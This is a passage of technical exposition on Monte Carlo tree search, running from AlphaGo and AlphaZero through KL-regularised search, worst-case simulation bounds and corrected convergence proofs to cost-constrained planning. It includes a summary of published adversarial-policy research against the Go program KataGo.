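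At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value. A few lucky evaluations can give a rarely visited move a high average, but a move collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search continues.

The policy network trained to imitate human players worked better as the prior than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

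### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games in a tournament against other Go programs. Silver and colleagues switched off its components one at a time and measured how its Elo rating changed. A 230-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to winning 79% of games. The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929.

| Version of AlphaGo, 5 seconds per move | Elo rating |
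|---|---|
| Full program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network (a simpler policy supplies the prior) | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The gap between the first and last rows implies that the full program would lose to its own policy network about once in 2,700 games. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, though he won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one, according to the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo evolution*.

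In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learns without human games. It starts from random play and is given only the rules. One network supplies both the prior and the value, and there are no rollouts. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's visit counts and its value matches the game's result. The improved network then plays the next games. This is a form of policy iteration in which tree search improves the policy.

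After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, it was almost as strong as the version that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The network had learned much of what search could find, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

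AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero replaced the rules of the game with a learned model, which let it play Atari video games as well. Researchers were still using this kind of search widely in 2026. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) list uses in board games, single-agent puzzles, continuous control and the reasoning of large language models. In one of their experiments, a language model plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with the help of tree search. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) analyses games with KataGo, an open-source program trained similarly to AlphaZero, using only 100 simulations per position.

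Tree search is hard to run in parallel because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. In *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2026), Oren, de Vries and colleagues credit AlphaZero-style search with milestones in games, robotics and algorithm discovery, and present an alternative that advances many sampled trajectories in parallel. In their tests, it outperformed a popular modern version of tree search.

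### What Go supplied

Go gave these programs four things that an organisation with a trusted routine usually lacks.

The rules of Go let the search simulate each move exactly, so more simulations bring its estimate closer to the truth. Each move also leads to a single new position, so the search can revisit that position many times, unlike in a large SysAdmin ring, where one action can lead to many different states.

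Self-play could produce as much data as the hardware allowed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, almost a thousand times the 5,000 runs in each of Castellini and colleagues' SysAdmin logs. If each run lasted a working day, a real maintenance team would take years to record 5,000 of them.

Losing a game of Go also harms nobody, so AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves and learn from games that both sides played badly. A hospital could not let a program reboot its servers at random for the first few thousand attempts.

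In Go, the reward follows directly from the result, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In SysAdmin, the designer has to choose the reward, for example by making the penalty for a reboot equal to the reward for one working machine in one step, and a different choice could change the best policy.

MuZero's learned model takes the place of a missing simulator, but its accuracy depends on the data. This becomes a serious problem when the program has only logged data and cannot collect more. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines MuZero Unplugged, a version that learns only from logged data. Its search can reach states that the log does not cover, where the model's predictions may be wrong. The next step of the search builds on those predictions, so the errors grow with depth.

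Liu and colleagues replaced the tree search with a one-step look-ahead and added a penalty for departing from the better actions in the log. On a large benchmark of logged Atari games, their program achieved a normalised score of 194%, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged. It reached 150% in one hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours. The scores show that deeper planning with a model learned from a log can take far more computation and still give a worse policy, but they do not separate the effect of the shorter search from that of the penalty.

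### Attacks on superhuman programs

Even with an exact simulator, a program can be strong on average and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not see the network's weights.

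The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule added, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

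Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. A Go expert among the researchers learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only gradually. Against the unpatched network, the ring attack won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search. At 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attack won 97.3% of games. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures rest on 50 games each, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

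A likely reason for the slow improvement is that nearly every simulation ends in an estimate by the same network. If its estimates are wrong for rings of stones, averaging a million of them preserves the error. The search can correct it only by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture. Galperin raised a similar concern about backgammon in 1994.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

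Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new attackers beat all of them. The first defence was more of this training, which later networks had received. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness.

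| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
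| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The fourth and fifth rows show that searching with eight times as many visits reduced one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. But even 65,536 visits were not enough against the attacker from the final round. More search is not a dependable defence because its effect varies with the weakness being exploited.

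An ordinary MDP has no opponent looking for weaknesses, but a planner's tendency to pick overestimated actions has a similar effect.

### Visit counts as a penalised optimum

PUCT starts from a learned policy, so an engineer might try to keep the search near a trusted baseline by using that baseline in place of the network's prior P. The aim would be for the search to depart from the baseline only for good reason. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) worked out how strongly PUCT ties the search to its prior.

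Let k be the number of actions in a position, and drop s from the notation. Define the visit share of action a as

y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (k + N)

The added 1 avoids division by zero for untried actions. Rearranging gives 1/(1 + n(a)) = 1/((k + N) · y(a)), and putting this into the PUCT rule turns the score of action a into

Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a), where λ = c · √N / (k + N)

An action's bonus is therefore large when its visit share is small relative to its prior.

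Now consider a different problem, which does not mention simulations. Choose the probabilities y(a) to maximise

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the expected value of acting according to y. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)) over all actions. It is zero when y equals P, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action where P(a) is positive.

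If y(a) increases slightly, this objective changes at the rate Q(a) + λ · P(a)/y(a), which is exactly the PUCT score. One more visit to an action also reduces the shares of the others, but that correction is the same whichever action receives the visit, so the ranking stands. Each simulation thus goes to the action that would raise the penalised objective fastest. At the optimum, all the scores equal a common number α, so

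y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Grill and colleagues proved that if this optimum stays fixed, no visit share ends up further from it than (k − 1)/(k + N). In a real search the optimum moves, because both Q and λ change, and the visit counts follow it approximately.

The penalty weight λ rises until the number of simulations, N, equals the number of actions. It then falls, eventually in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations roughly halves it. With AlphaGo's c = 5 and 250 legal moves, λ is 0.158 after 250 simulations, 0.108 after 1,600 and 0.016 after 100,000.

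A case with two actions shows the effect on behaviour. The prior gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B a probability of 0.1. The search estimates their values at 0.5 and 0.6, and these estimates never change. With c = 1, the penalised optimum is as follows:

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.264 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.098 | 68% | 32% |
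| 1,000 | 0.032 | 27% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 9% | 91% |

Between the first row and the last, the policy moves from near the prior to almost its opposite only because the search has run longer, with no new information about A or B. B's share passes 50% after about 250 simulations. A program that plays the most visited action, as AlphaGo does, would switch from always choosing A to always choosing B at about that point.

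Grill and colleagues found the same pattern in UCT, with a different measure of divergence and a uniform prior. They also modified MuZero to use the exact penalised optimum instead of visit counts. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, this helped considerably with 5 simulations per move but only a little with 50. Five visits are too few to represent a probability for each of up to 18 actions.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Oren and colleagues, describes a standard modern variant called GumbelMCTS, which chooses actions inside the tree with probability proportional to P(a) · exp(β · Q(a)). The factor β increases with the number of visits to the most visited action, so the prior P(a) again matters less as the search goes on.

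In AlphaGo Zero and its successors, the prior also changes during training. The network is trained towards the result of each search, and the next search is kept close to the updated network. Through many small changes, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman play in days. This works very well for learning Go, but staying close to the latest network does not keep behaviour close to the original policy.

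### A fixed penalty

The learned policy's weight in the search does not have to shrink. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues wanted programs that play well but choose moves a person might choose. Programs trained only to imitate people tend to be weaker than the best humans, and programs trained by self-play can be hard for people to understand or cooperate with.

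In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues ran tree search with a prior trained on human games. With suitable settings, it was both stronger than imitation alone and better at predicting human moves. For the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at the same time, they developed an algorithm called piKL. It maximises

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(y, P)

where P is a policy trained on human games and the designer fixes λ in advance. The order of y and P inside the divergence is the reverse of that for PUCT. For given values of Q, the solution makes y(a) proportional to P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). In Diplomacy, the values depend on what the other players do, so piKL updates all the players' policies over many rounds. The resulting program predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation policy and played substantially better. Jacob and colleagues also extended the method to Hanabi, a cooperative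 card game.

In the example with two actions, a fixed λ of 0.1 gives B a probability of 23%. That probability is the same after 10 simulations or 10 million, as long as the estimates of 0.5 and 0.6 do not change. The designer can therefore decide how far the program may drift for a given estimated gain.

### No bound on the loss

With either kind of penalty, the penalised optimum has an estimated value at least as high as the prior's, because the prior is always one of the options and carries no penalty. But the search's estimates may be wrong, so neither penalty guarantees that the new policy will actually be nearly as good as the prior.

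Suppose the true value of B is −1 and the estimate of 0.6 comes from a faulty model. The prior policy, which chooses B 10% of the time, has a true expected value of 0.35. This falls to 0.15 with a fixed λ of 0.1, and to −0.87 with PUCT's weight after 10,000 simulations. The fixed penalty does far better, but only because the estimate for B was barely higher than that for A. If the faulty model had estimated B at 1.0, the same penalty would have given B a probability of 94%, with a true expected value of −0.91 for the policy.

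A larger λ would reduce the damage, but it would also hold back changes that the data support well, because the penalty applies the same λ to every action, whether its estimate comes from thousands of observations or from one. SPIBB does take the number of observations into account.

PUCT counts how many times each action has been simulated. If the simulator is a model estimated from a log, 10,000 simulated visits to an action may all depend on a single record of what happened when someone tried it. Those visits still reduce the prior's influence as much as they would if the log contained 10,000 such records.

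## Worst cases and corrected proofs, 2007 to 2026

The running time of tree search depends on the number of simulations. In the worst case, UCT needs far more simulations to reach a good decision than an exhaustive search of the same tree would.

### The D-chain

Coquelin and Munos demonstrated this in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) with a small deterministic problem now called the D-chain. The agent chooses up to D times whether to stop or continue. Stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero at the last. Continuing all D times gives the best possible reward, 1.

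With D = 20, an agent that stops immediately receives 0.95. If it continues, stopping at the next steps gives 0.90, 0.85 and so on, so the best path looks worse with every step until the end. UCT therefore receives lower rewards when it continues than when it stops immediately, unless it reaches the end. Its exploration bonus guarantees that it will eventually do so, but every choice along the way adds to the delay.

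The length of the delay is easiest to derive for a variant of UCT that Coquelin and Munos proposed. If a search has visited a state m times and tried an action there m_a times, the variant gives that action a bonus of √(√m / m_a). This polynomial bonus grows faster than UCT's logarithmic one, so the search returns to neglected actions sooner. The 2007 proof contained a slip, so the steps below follow the corrected version by Orseau and Munos.

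Let m_d be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times, counted just before the simulation that first earns the reward of 1. In that simulation, the rule chooses to continue at every depth. Consider the choice at depth d − 1. Stopping there has always paid exactly 1 − d/D, while the simulations that continued have earned at most 1 − (d + 1)/D. The average for continuing is therefore lower by at least 1/D, and its bonus has to make up the difference:

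√(√m_{d−1} / m_d) ≥ 1/D

Rearranging gives the recursion

m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / D²)²

Dividing both sides by D⁴ turns this into plain squaring:

m_{d−1} / D⁴ ≥ (m_d / D⁴)²

If the ratio m_d / D⁴ is at least 2 at some depth d, this lower bound squares with each level nearer the root, rising to 4, then 16, then 256, and reaching 2^(2^d) after d levels.

Near the end of the chain the visit counts are too small for squaring to help, but a weaker fact applies. Continuing has the lower average, so it can win only with a bonus at least as large as that for stopping, which means it has had no more visits. Each level towards the root therefore has at least twice as many visits as the one below, m_{d−1} ≥ 2·m_d. Starting from a single visit at depth D − 1, about 1 + 4·log₂D doublings bring the count to 2D⁴, and squaring takes over for the remaining levels. The number of simulations T before the search first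 finds the reward of 1 then satisfies

T ≥ 2^(2^k), where k = D − 2 − 4·log₂D, rounded down

For D = 30, k is 8 and the bound is 2^256, or about 10^77 simulations. An exhaustive search of a binary tree of that depth examines 2^30 endings, about a billion. For D = 25, k is 4 and the formula gives 2^16, or 65,536, which is less than the 34 million endings of the full tree. Rounding makes the formula loose at this depth. Working through the doublings and squarings one level at a time gives a bound of about 2.8 trillion simulations.

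### AlphaZero's rule and UCT

The same argument applies to PUCT, the rule that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use. Orseau and Munos assume that the policy network gives both actions a prior of 1/2, and write c for half of PUCT's constant. The recursion becomes m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / (cD))², and the bound is

T ≥ 2^(2^k), where k = D − 1 − 2·log₂(cD), rounded down

Squaring begins after fewer doublings here, because the count only has to reach 2c²D² instead of 2D⁴.

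UCT's own bonus, √(2 ln m / m_a), leads to

m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d / (2D²))

Each level now exponentiates the count instead of squaring it, so the bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

| Selection rule | Depth D | Endings in the full tree | Minimum simulations before the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial bonus | 25 | 34 million | 65,536 |
| Polynomial bonus | 30 | 1.1 billion | 2^256, about 10^77 |
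| AlphaZero's rule, constant 4, equal priors | 20 | 1 million | 2^256, about 10^77 |
| UCT | 16 | 65,536 | e^32, about 8 × 10^13 |
| UCT | 18 | 262,144 | a number with about 2.9 trillion digits |

These values follow from the formulas, but some of the examples printed in the 2024 paper do not. They are too large, such as 2^1024 for the polynomial bonus at depth 25. The 2007 paper's figure of 10^156,837 simulations at depth 20 is also wrong. Coquelin and Munos summed the exponents in their induction as 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., but repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4 + .... At depth 20, the corrected argument guarantees only the 2^19 simulations that come from doubling, about half a million.

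A program could escape the trap by marking finished branches and never visiting them again. Orseau and Munos point out that this works only because the chain is deterministic and its branches end. If each branch continued indefinitely, the search would have no finished branches to rule out.

Missing the best path on the D-chain matters little, because stopping at once gives a reward only 1/D below the best. A similar trap can cause a much larger loss. Suppose one action at the root gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the other leads to a tree with 512 endings, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with 0. UCT may have to visit this tree 512 times to find the good ending. While the tree's average reward is zero, the exploration bonus must reach 0.5 before each visit, so the 512th visit cannot come before ln n is about 64, where n is the total number of simulations. This takes more than 10^27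 simulations, and until then UCT recommends the action with the certain reward, which is half the best available.

Coquelin and Munos attributed UCT's poor worst-case performance to excessive optimism. UCT's bonus is supposed to keep each action's score above its true value. Deep in a trap, however, the payoffs come from a search that has not yet found the good continuation, so the score can stay below the true value for a very long time.

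"Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search" (2007) proposed two safer methods. One enlarges the exploration bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, which limits the total loss after n simulations to roughly (1 + √2)^D · √n, where D is the depth of the tree. The other treats each leaf as a separate bandit arm, with a loss of order 2^D divided by the gap in value between the best leaf and the second best. Both replace a doubly exponential worst case with an exponential one, but they are less selective about which branches they explore. If one branch of the tree contained only rewards of zero and the other only rewards of one, the method with the enlarged bonus would still sample both almost equally for a time exponential in D.

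### The gap in the 2006 proof

The D-chain does not contradict Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem, which describes what happens after enough simulations. The theorem's proof has a separate problem, because at each level of the tree it assumes that the probability of a large deviation from the expected regret of the level below shrinks exponentially.

In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu traced this assumption to a lemma that applies only if certain random quantities are conditionally independent, which they are not. They also cited earlier work on ordinary bandits suggesting that the step cannot be repaired as stated. Even with payoffs from fixed distributions, the regret of UCB concentrates only polynomially, and when the run length is not known in advance, no strategy can achieve exponential concentration in general.

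An example with two slot machines shows why. One always pays 0.9, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing, so it is slightly better on average. If the better machine starts with a run of failures, UCB1 neglects it until the logarithmic bonus has grown enough to offset its average of zero. Each extra failure makes the opening run 20 times less likely but the period of neglect only about 1.5 times longer. The probability of a long period of neglect therefore falls as a power of its length, much more slowly than exponentially.

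Shah and colleagues repaired the method by changing the bonus. For an action tried s times in a state visited t times, theirs is proportional to

t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

For an action with 100 visits, when the state's total reaches 10,000 visits, the new bonus is 1.0 if the constant is 1, and UCB1's is 0.43. If the action still has 100 visits when the total reaches 100 million, the new bonus is 10 and UCB1's is 0.61. An unlucky start therefore does less lasting damage with the new bonus. Shah and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which is proportional to t^(1/2)/s, is also polynomial.

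Their theorem covers a tree of fixed depth H in which an existing estimate supplies the values at the bottom. If those values are wrong by at most ε₀, then after n simulations the expected estimate at the root is wrong by at most

γ^H · ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

Discounting shrinks the error from the bottom of the tree, and quadrupling the number of simulations halves the bound on the remaining error. This proves that tree search with the new bonus converges and gives the rate in n. Later work that relies on the 2006 theorem has the same gap, which matters again for MCTS-SPIBB, the tree search version of SPIBB.

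The O notation hides a severe dependence on depth. The proof requires the probability of a deviation at the bottom of the tree to fall at least as fast as some power of the deviation's size, and the required power grows about fourfold with each level. For a tree of depth 10 it exceeds 2.4 million. Bounded, independent payoffs satisfy the condition for any power, but the constants become larger.

The doubly exponential bound for the D-chain uses the repaired bonus, up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and there is no discounting, the search on a chain of 30 levels has found no reward above 29/30 after 2^256 simulations. Its error is then at least 1/30, so a bound of the form constant · n^(−1/2) would need a constant of more than 10^37. A much larger factor would shorten the delay, but it would do so by making the search more uniform, as in Coquelin and Munos's safer method.

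Shah and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of AlphaGo Zero's training loop. It alternates tree search at randomly sampled states with a nearest-neighbour rule that extends the results to all other states. When the states are points in a d-dimensional space and the value function is smooth, learning it to within ε takes about (1/ε)^(4+d) samples, and every method needs at least about (1/ε)^(2+d). When ε = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies both figures by ten. Search from a single state avoids this growth, which arises from learning a value function for every state.

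### Random transitions

The repaired theorem assumes that each action leads to one known next state, as in Go. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends it to random transitions with fixed probabilities. The proof splits each step of the tree into an upper layer, where the search chooses an action, and a lower layer, where chance picks the next state. In the lower layer, a standard inequality keeps the number of visits to each successor close to its expected share. The average for each action then converges as the proof by Shah and colleagues requires, so their result applies to the choice between actions.

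Cömer and colleagues say this theorem lets a user calculate how many simulations will give a near-optimal answer with a chosen probability, which they describe as very powerful for safety-critical uses. But the calculation needs an estimate of the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, and a user who knew that gap would already know much of what the search is meant to find out. The constants also depend on the number of possible next states, which reaches 34 billion in the 35-machine SysAdmin ring. Cömer and colleagues ran their experiment on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, where the regret in a state next to the goal and its spread over ten runs both fell as the number of simulations grew.

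A related group of algorithms replaces the average in each node by a power mean. If the search has chosen action a in a share w(a) of its visits, the value of the state is

(Σ w(a) · Q(a)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For two actions worth 0.2 and 0.9 with 10% and 90% of the visits, the average is 0.83 and the power mean with p = 4 is 0.88. Occasional visits to bad actions lower the estimate less than they would with the ordinary average.

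*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* combines the power mean with the polynomial bonus and merges nodes that represent the same state at the same depth, as Kearns and colleagues suggested for sparse sampling. Its root error is O(n^(−1/2)) for a fixed horizon, even with random transitions. In a four-machine SysAdmin ring, a tree ten levels deep could need about 10^19 nodes without merging. Merging reduces this to at most 176, one for each of 16 states at 11 depths. The algorithm keeps depths separate because a state's value depends on how many steps remain. Merging across depths saves more memory but can leave an error that further simulations do not remove. Merging does not help in the D-chain, where no two paths lead to the same state.

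Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, treats continuous actions, such as the angle of a robot's joint, and proves that the error is of order n^(−ζ) for some ζ below 1/2, provided that similar actions have similar values. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) extends the power-mean proof to robust planning, which allows for errors in the model.

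*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the polynomial bonus to plan for a cautious agent. Its algorithm minimises (1/β) · ln E[exp(βz)] instead of the expected cost, where z is the total cost and a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. The error still falls as n^(−1/2), but the bound for a single choice includes a factor of exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. This factor is about 22,000 when βR is 5.

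### TrailBlazer

All these proofs keep UCT's general plan and give rates that may take effect only after an enormous number of simulations. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026) takes a different approach with TrailBlazer, a planner designed around its worst case. TrailBlazer dates from 2016, but the paper appeared on arXiv only in 2026.

TrailBlazer searches a tree in which choices alternate with chance events. Each node receives two limits from the node above, one on the random noise in its estimate and one on the systematic error. At a chance event, the algorithm samples as many next states as the noise limit requires and averages their values. At a choice, it estimates each action's value more and more precisely and drops any action whose upper bound falls below another's lower bound. If only one action is left, the algorithm passes the node's original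 limits on to it.

Treating random noise separately from systematic error saves a lot of computation. When a node averages the values of 1,000 next states, independent noise in those values largely cancels out, so each estimate can be rough. Systematic errors do not cancel, so the algorithm has to control them separately. Sparse sampling does not distinguish between the two and estimates every next state thoroughly.

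If each action has at most N possible next states, TrailBlazer estimates the value of the current state to within ε using a number of simulator calls of order

(1/ε)^max(2, log(Nκ)/log(1/γ))

leaving out small corrections. Here κ lies between 1 and the number of actions, and roughly measures how many actions per state remain plausible as the search goes deeper. With γ = 0.9, two actions and two possible next states, the exponent lies between 6.6 and 13.2. For the 35-machine ring, it would be at least 230.

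A second bound on the number of calls does not depend on N and is of order (1/ε)^(2+d), where d measures how hard the good paths are to identify. If the best action beats the next best by at least a fixed margin in every state that matters, d is zero and the number of calls is of order 1/ε², the same as for estimating the value of one fixed policy by simulation. In hard problems d can be infinite, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

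### SmoothCruiser

SmoothCruiser, which Grill and colleagues published in 2019 and also posted to arXiv only in 2026, makes planning polynomial for every problem by changing the objective. Its extra reward for randomised actions is λ times the entropy of the policy, so the value of a state is no longer the largest Q but

λ · log Σ exp(Q(a)/λ)

This exceeds the maximum by at most λ · log K, where K is the number of actions. Unlike the maximum, it has no sharp corner where two actions are equally good, so a straight-line approximation works well near any point. If the estimates of Q are wrong by x, the approximation has an error of order x²/λ.

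An error of ε in the state's value therefore allows errors of order √ε in the Q values, which take about 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². SmoothCruiser makes these rough estimates first. It then draws one action from the resulting probabilities and estimates that action's value more accurately to correct the result. The required precision relaxes so quickly at deeper levels that the number of recursive calls is of order

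(1/ε) · (1/ε^(1/2)) · (1/ε^(1/4)) · … ≤ 1/ε²

Sparse sampling multiplies the number of samples by 1/ε² at every level. SmoothCruiser's final averaging adds another factor of 1/ε², for a total of about 1/ε⁴. The exponent stays at 4 even for γ = 0.99, where the worst case for the original objective is at least of order (1/ε)^69. The two results are compatible because SmoothCruiser estimates a different value, which can be up to λ · log K / (1 − γ) away from the original.

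Keeping that difference small makes the constants very large. With two actions and γ = 0.9, limiting it to 0.5 requires λ to be about 0.07. The smooth approximation then applies only when the requested precision is finer than about 0.002. At coarser precisions, the algorithm falls back on sparse sampling through as many as 165 levels. Grill and colleagues call SmoothCruiser impractical in most situations.

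Their proof also covers other smooth replacements for the maximum, provided that each behaves locally like a suitably weighted average. Jacob and colleagues used a fixed penalty for departing from a policy P to keep play close to human moves. This penalty replaces the maximum with λ · log Σ P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which meets the conditions. Such a penalty therefore keeps the policy closer to a baseline and also makes planning easier in theory.

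### Why practice is often better

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that the worst-case results do not explain UCT's success in games such as Go, where only a limited number of simulations is possible. According to its analysis, the difficulty for a single agent depends on the number of critical choices and not on their depth, while in two-player games the computation needed grows exponentially with their depth. The D-chain is an extreme case for a single agent, since the best reward requires the right choice at each of its D levels.

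Many benchmark problems are much easier than the worst cases. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examined 155 deterministic MDPs and found that in many of them, the action with the highest value under a random policy is also the optimal one, so one step of look-ahead followed by random play-outs is enough. Other problems need a few steps of look-ahead. The "effective horizon" combines the number of steps with the number of play-outs needed to tell the actions apart. The amount of simulation a simple planner needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is often much shorter than the full horizon. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), found that similar assumptions hold in many benchmarks with random transitions.

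The D-chain fails this test at the first choice. With D = 20, stopping gives a reward of 0.95, while continuing and then choosing at random gives about 0.85 on average. However, benchmarks are not a random sample of real problems, and a maintenance or treatment plan that brings benefits only after several expensive or difficult steps may be more like the D-chain.

A good guiding policy can also greatly reduce the number of simulations. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) discusses Levin tree search, a method for deterministic problems. Levin tree search examines at most 1 + d/π nodes before it reaches a solution at depth d, where π is the probability that the guiding policy follows the whole path to the solution. For a solution 50 steps away in a binary tree, the limit is about 9,700 nodes if the policy gives each correct step a probability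 of 0.9, and about 6 × 10^16 if it has no preference between branches. Even with a policy that has no preference, the limit for the 30-level chain is about 3 × 10^10, far below the 10^77 for tree search with the polynomial bonus, because Levin tree search follows the policy and ignores the misleading rewards.

With very few simulations, UCT can fail in the opposite way, by exploring too much. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) examines searches by AI agents limited to tens to hundreds of evaluations, far fewer than UCT's convergence guarantees require. When the rewards differ little, the exploration bonus dominates the score, and all options look about equally promising. The search produces wide, shallow trees and rarely follows one line of improvement far enough to benefit from it.

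## Tree search with a cost budget, 2018 to 2026

UCT looks for the action with the highest expected reward. In a constrained MDP, the planner must also keep the expected total cost within a budget Δ, and the best policy may then have to choose between actions at random.

### Why a single best action is not enough

Suppose a planner must choose between a risky action with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a safe action with a reward of 4 and no cost. The cost budget is 0.5. Plain UCT ignores costs, so it settles on the risky action, whose cost is twice the budget. A search that rejects every action over budget chooses the safe action and gets a reward of 4.

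A policy that takes the risky action with probability p earns 4 + 6p on average and has an expected cost of p. The budget therefore allows p = 0.5, which earns 7 on average. A search that always returns one best action cannot find this policy, however many simulations it runs. Even in longer problems, a single randomised choice is enough for an optimal policy when there is one budget.

Rejecting actions also fails for a more practical reason. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested a planner that ruled out any action whose average simulated cost exceeded the budget. Early in a search, this usually ruled out every action, so the planner chose at random. In one test with a budget of 1, its average cost was 12.74.

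### Dividing the budget among random outcomes

After each action, the planner needs a budget for the next decision. If the outcome was certain, it can subtract the cost just incurred from the current budget and divide the remainder by γ, but this simple update is not enough when outcomes are random.

Kurečka and colleagues give an example with a budget of 0.5. An action with no immediate cost leads, with equal probability, to a state where the agent can accept cost to gain reward or to a state where it must incur a cost of 1. The second state adds 0.5 to the expected cost, so the agent must incur no cost in the first to stay within the budget. A planner that keeps a budget of 0.5 in both states has an expected cost of 0.75.

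In general, the new budgets Δ(s′) must satisfy

expected immediate cost + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Δ(s′) ≤ Δ

Many divisions of the budget satisfy this condition, but some yield more reward than others. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a left or a right state, with a budget of 0.5 and no discounting. The left state offers the same two actions as before: a risky one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a safe one with a reward of 4 and no cost. The right state is the same except that the risky action's reward is only 6. A budget of 0.5 in each state yields an expected reward of 7 on the left and 5 on the right, or 6 on average. A budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right has the same expected cost but yields 10 and 4, or 7 on average. One outcome may therefore receive a larger budget than the agent had before it acted.

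*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with learning safe policies from logged data, uses a simpler rule:

Δ(s′) = V_C(s′) + (Δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ

Here V_C and Q_C are the lowest expected costs achievable from a state and from a state-action pair. Each outcome receives its lowest expected cost plus an equal share of the remaining budget. The rule uses the expected budget exactly, but it is not designed to maximise reward. In the left-right example, it gives each state 0.5.

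### A price on cost

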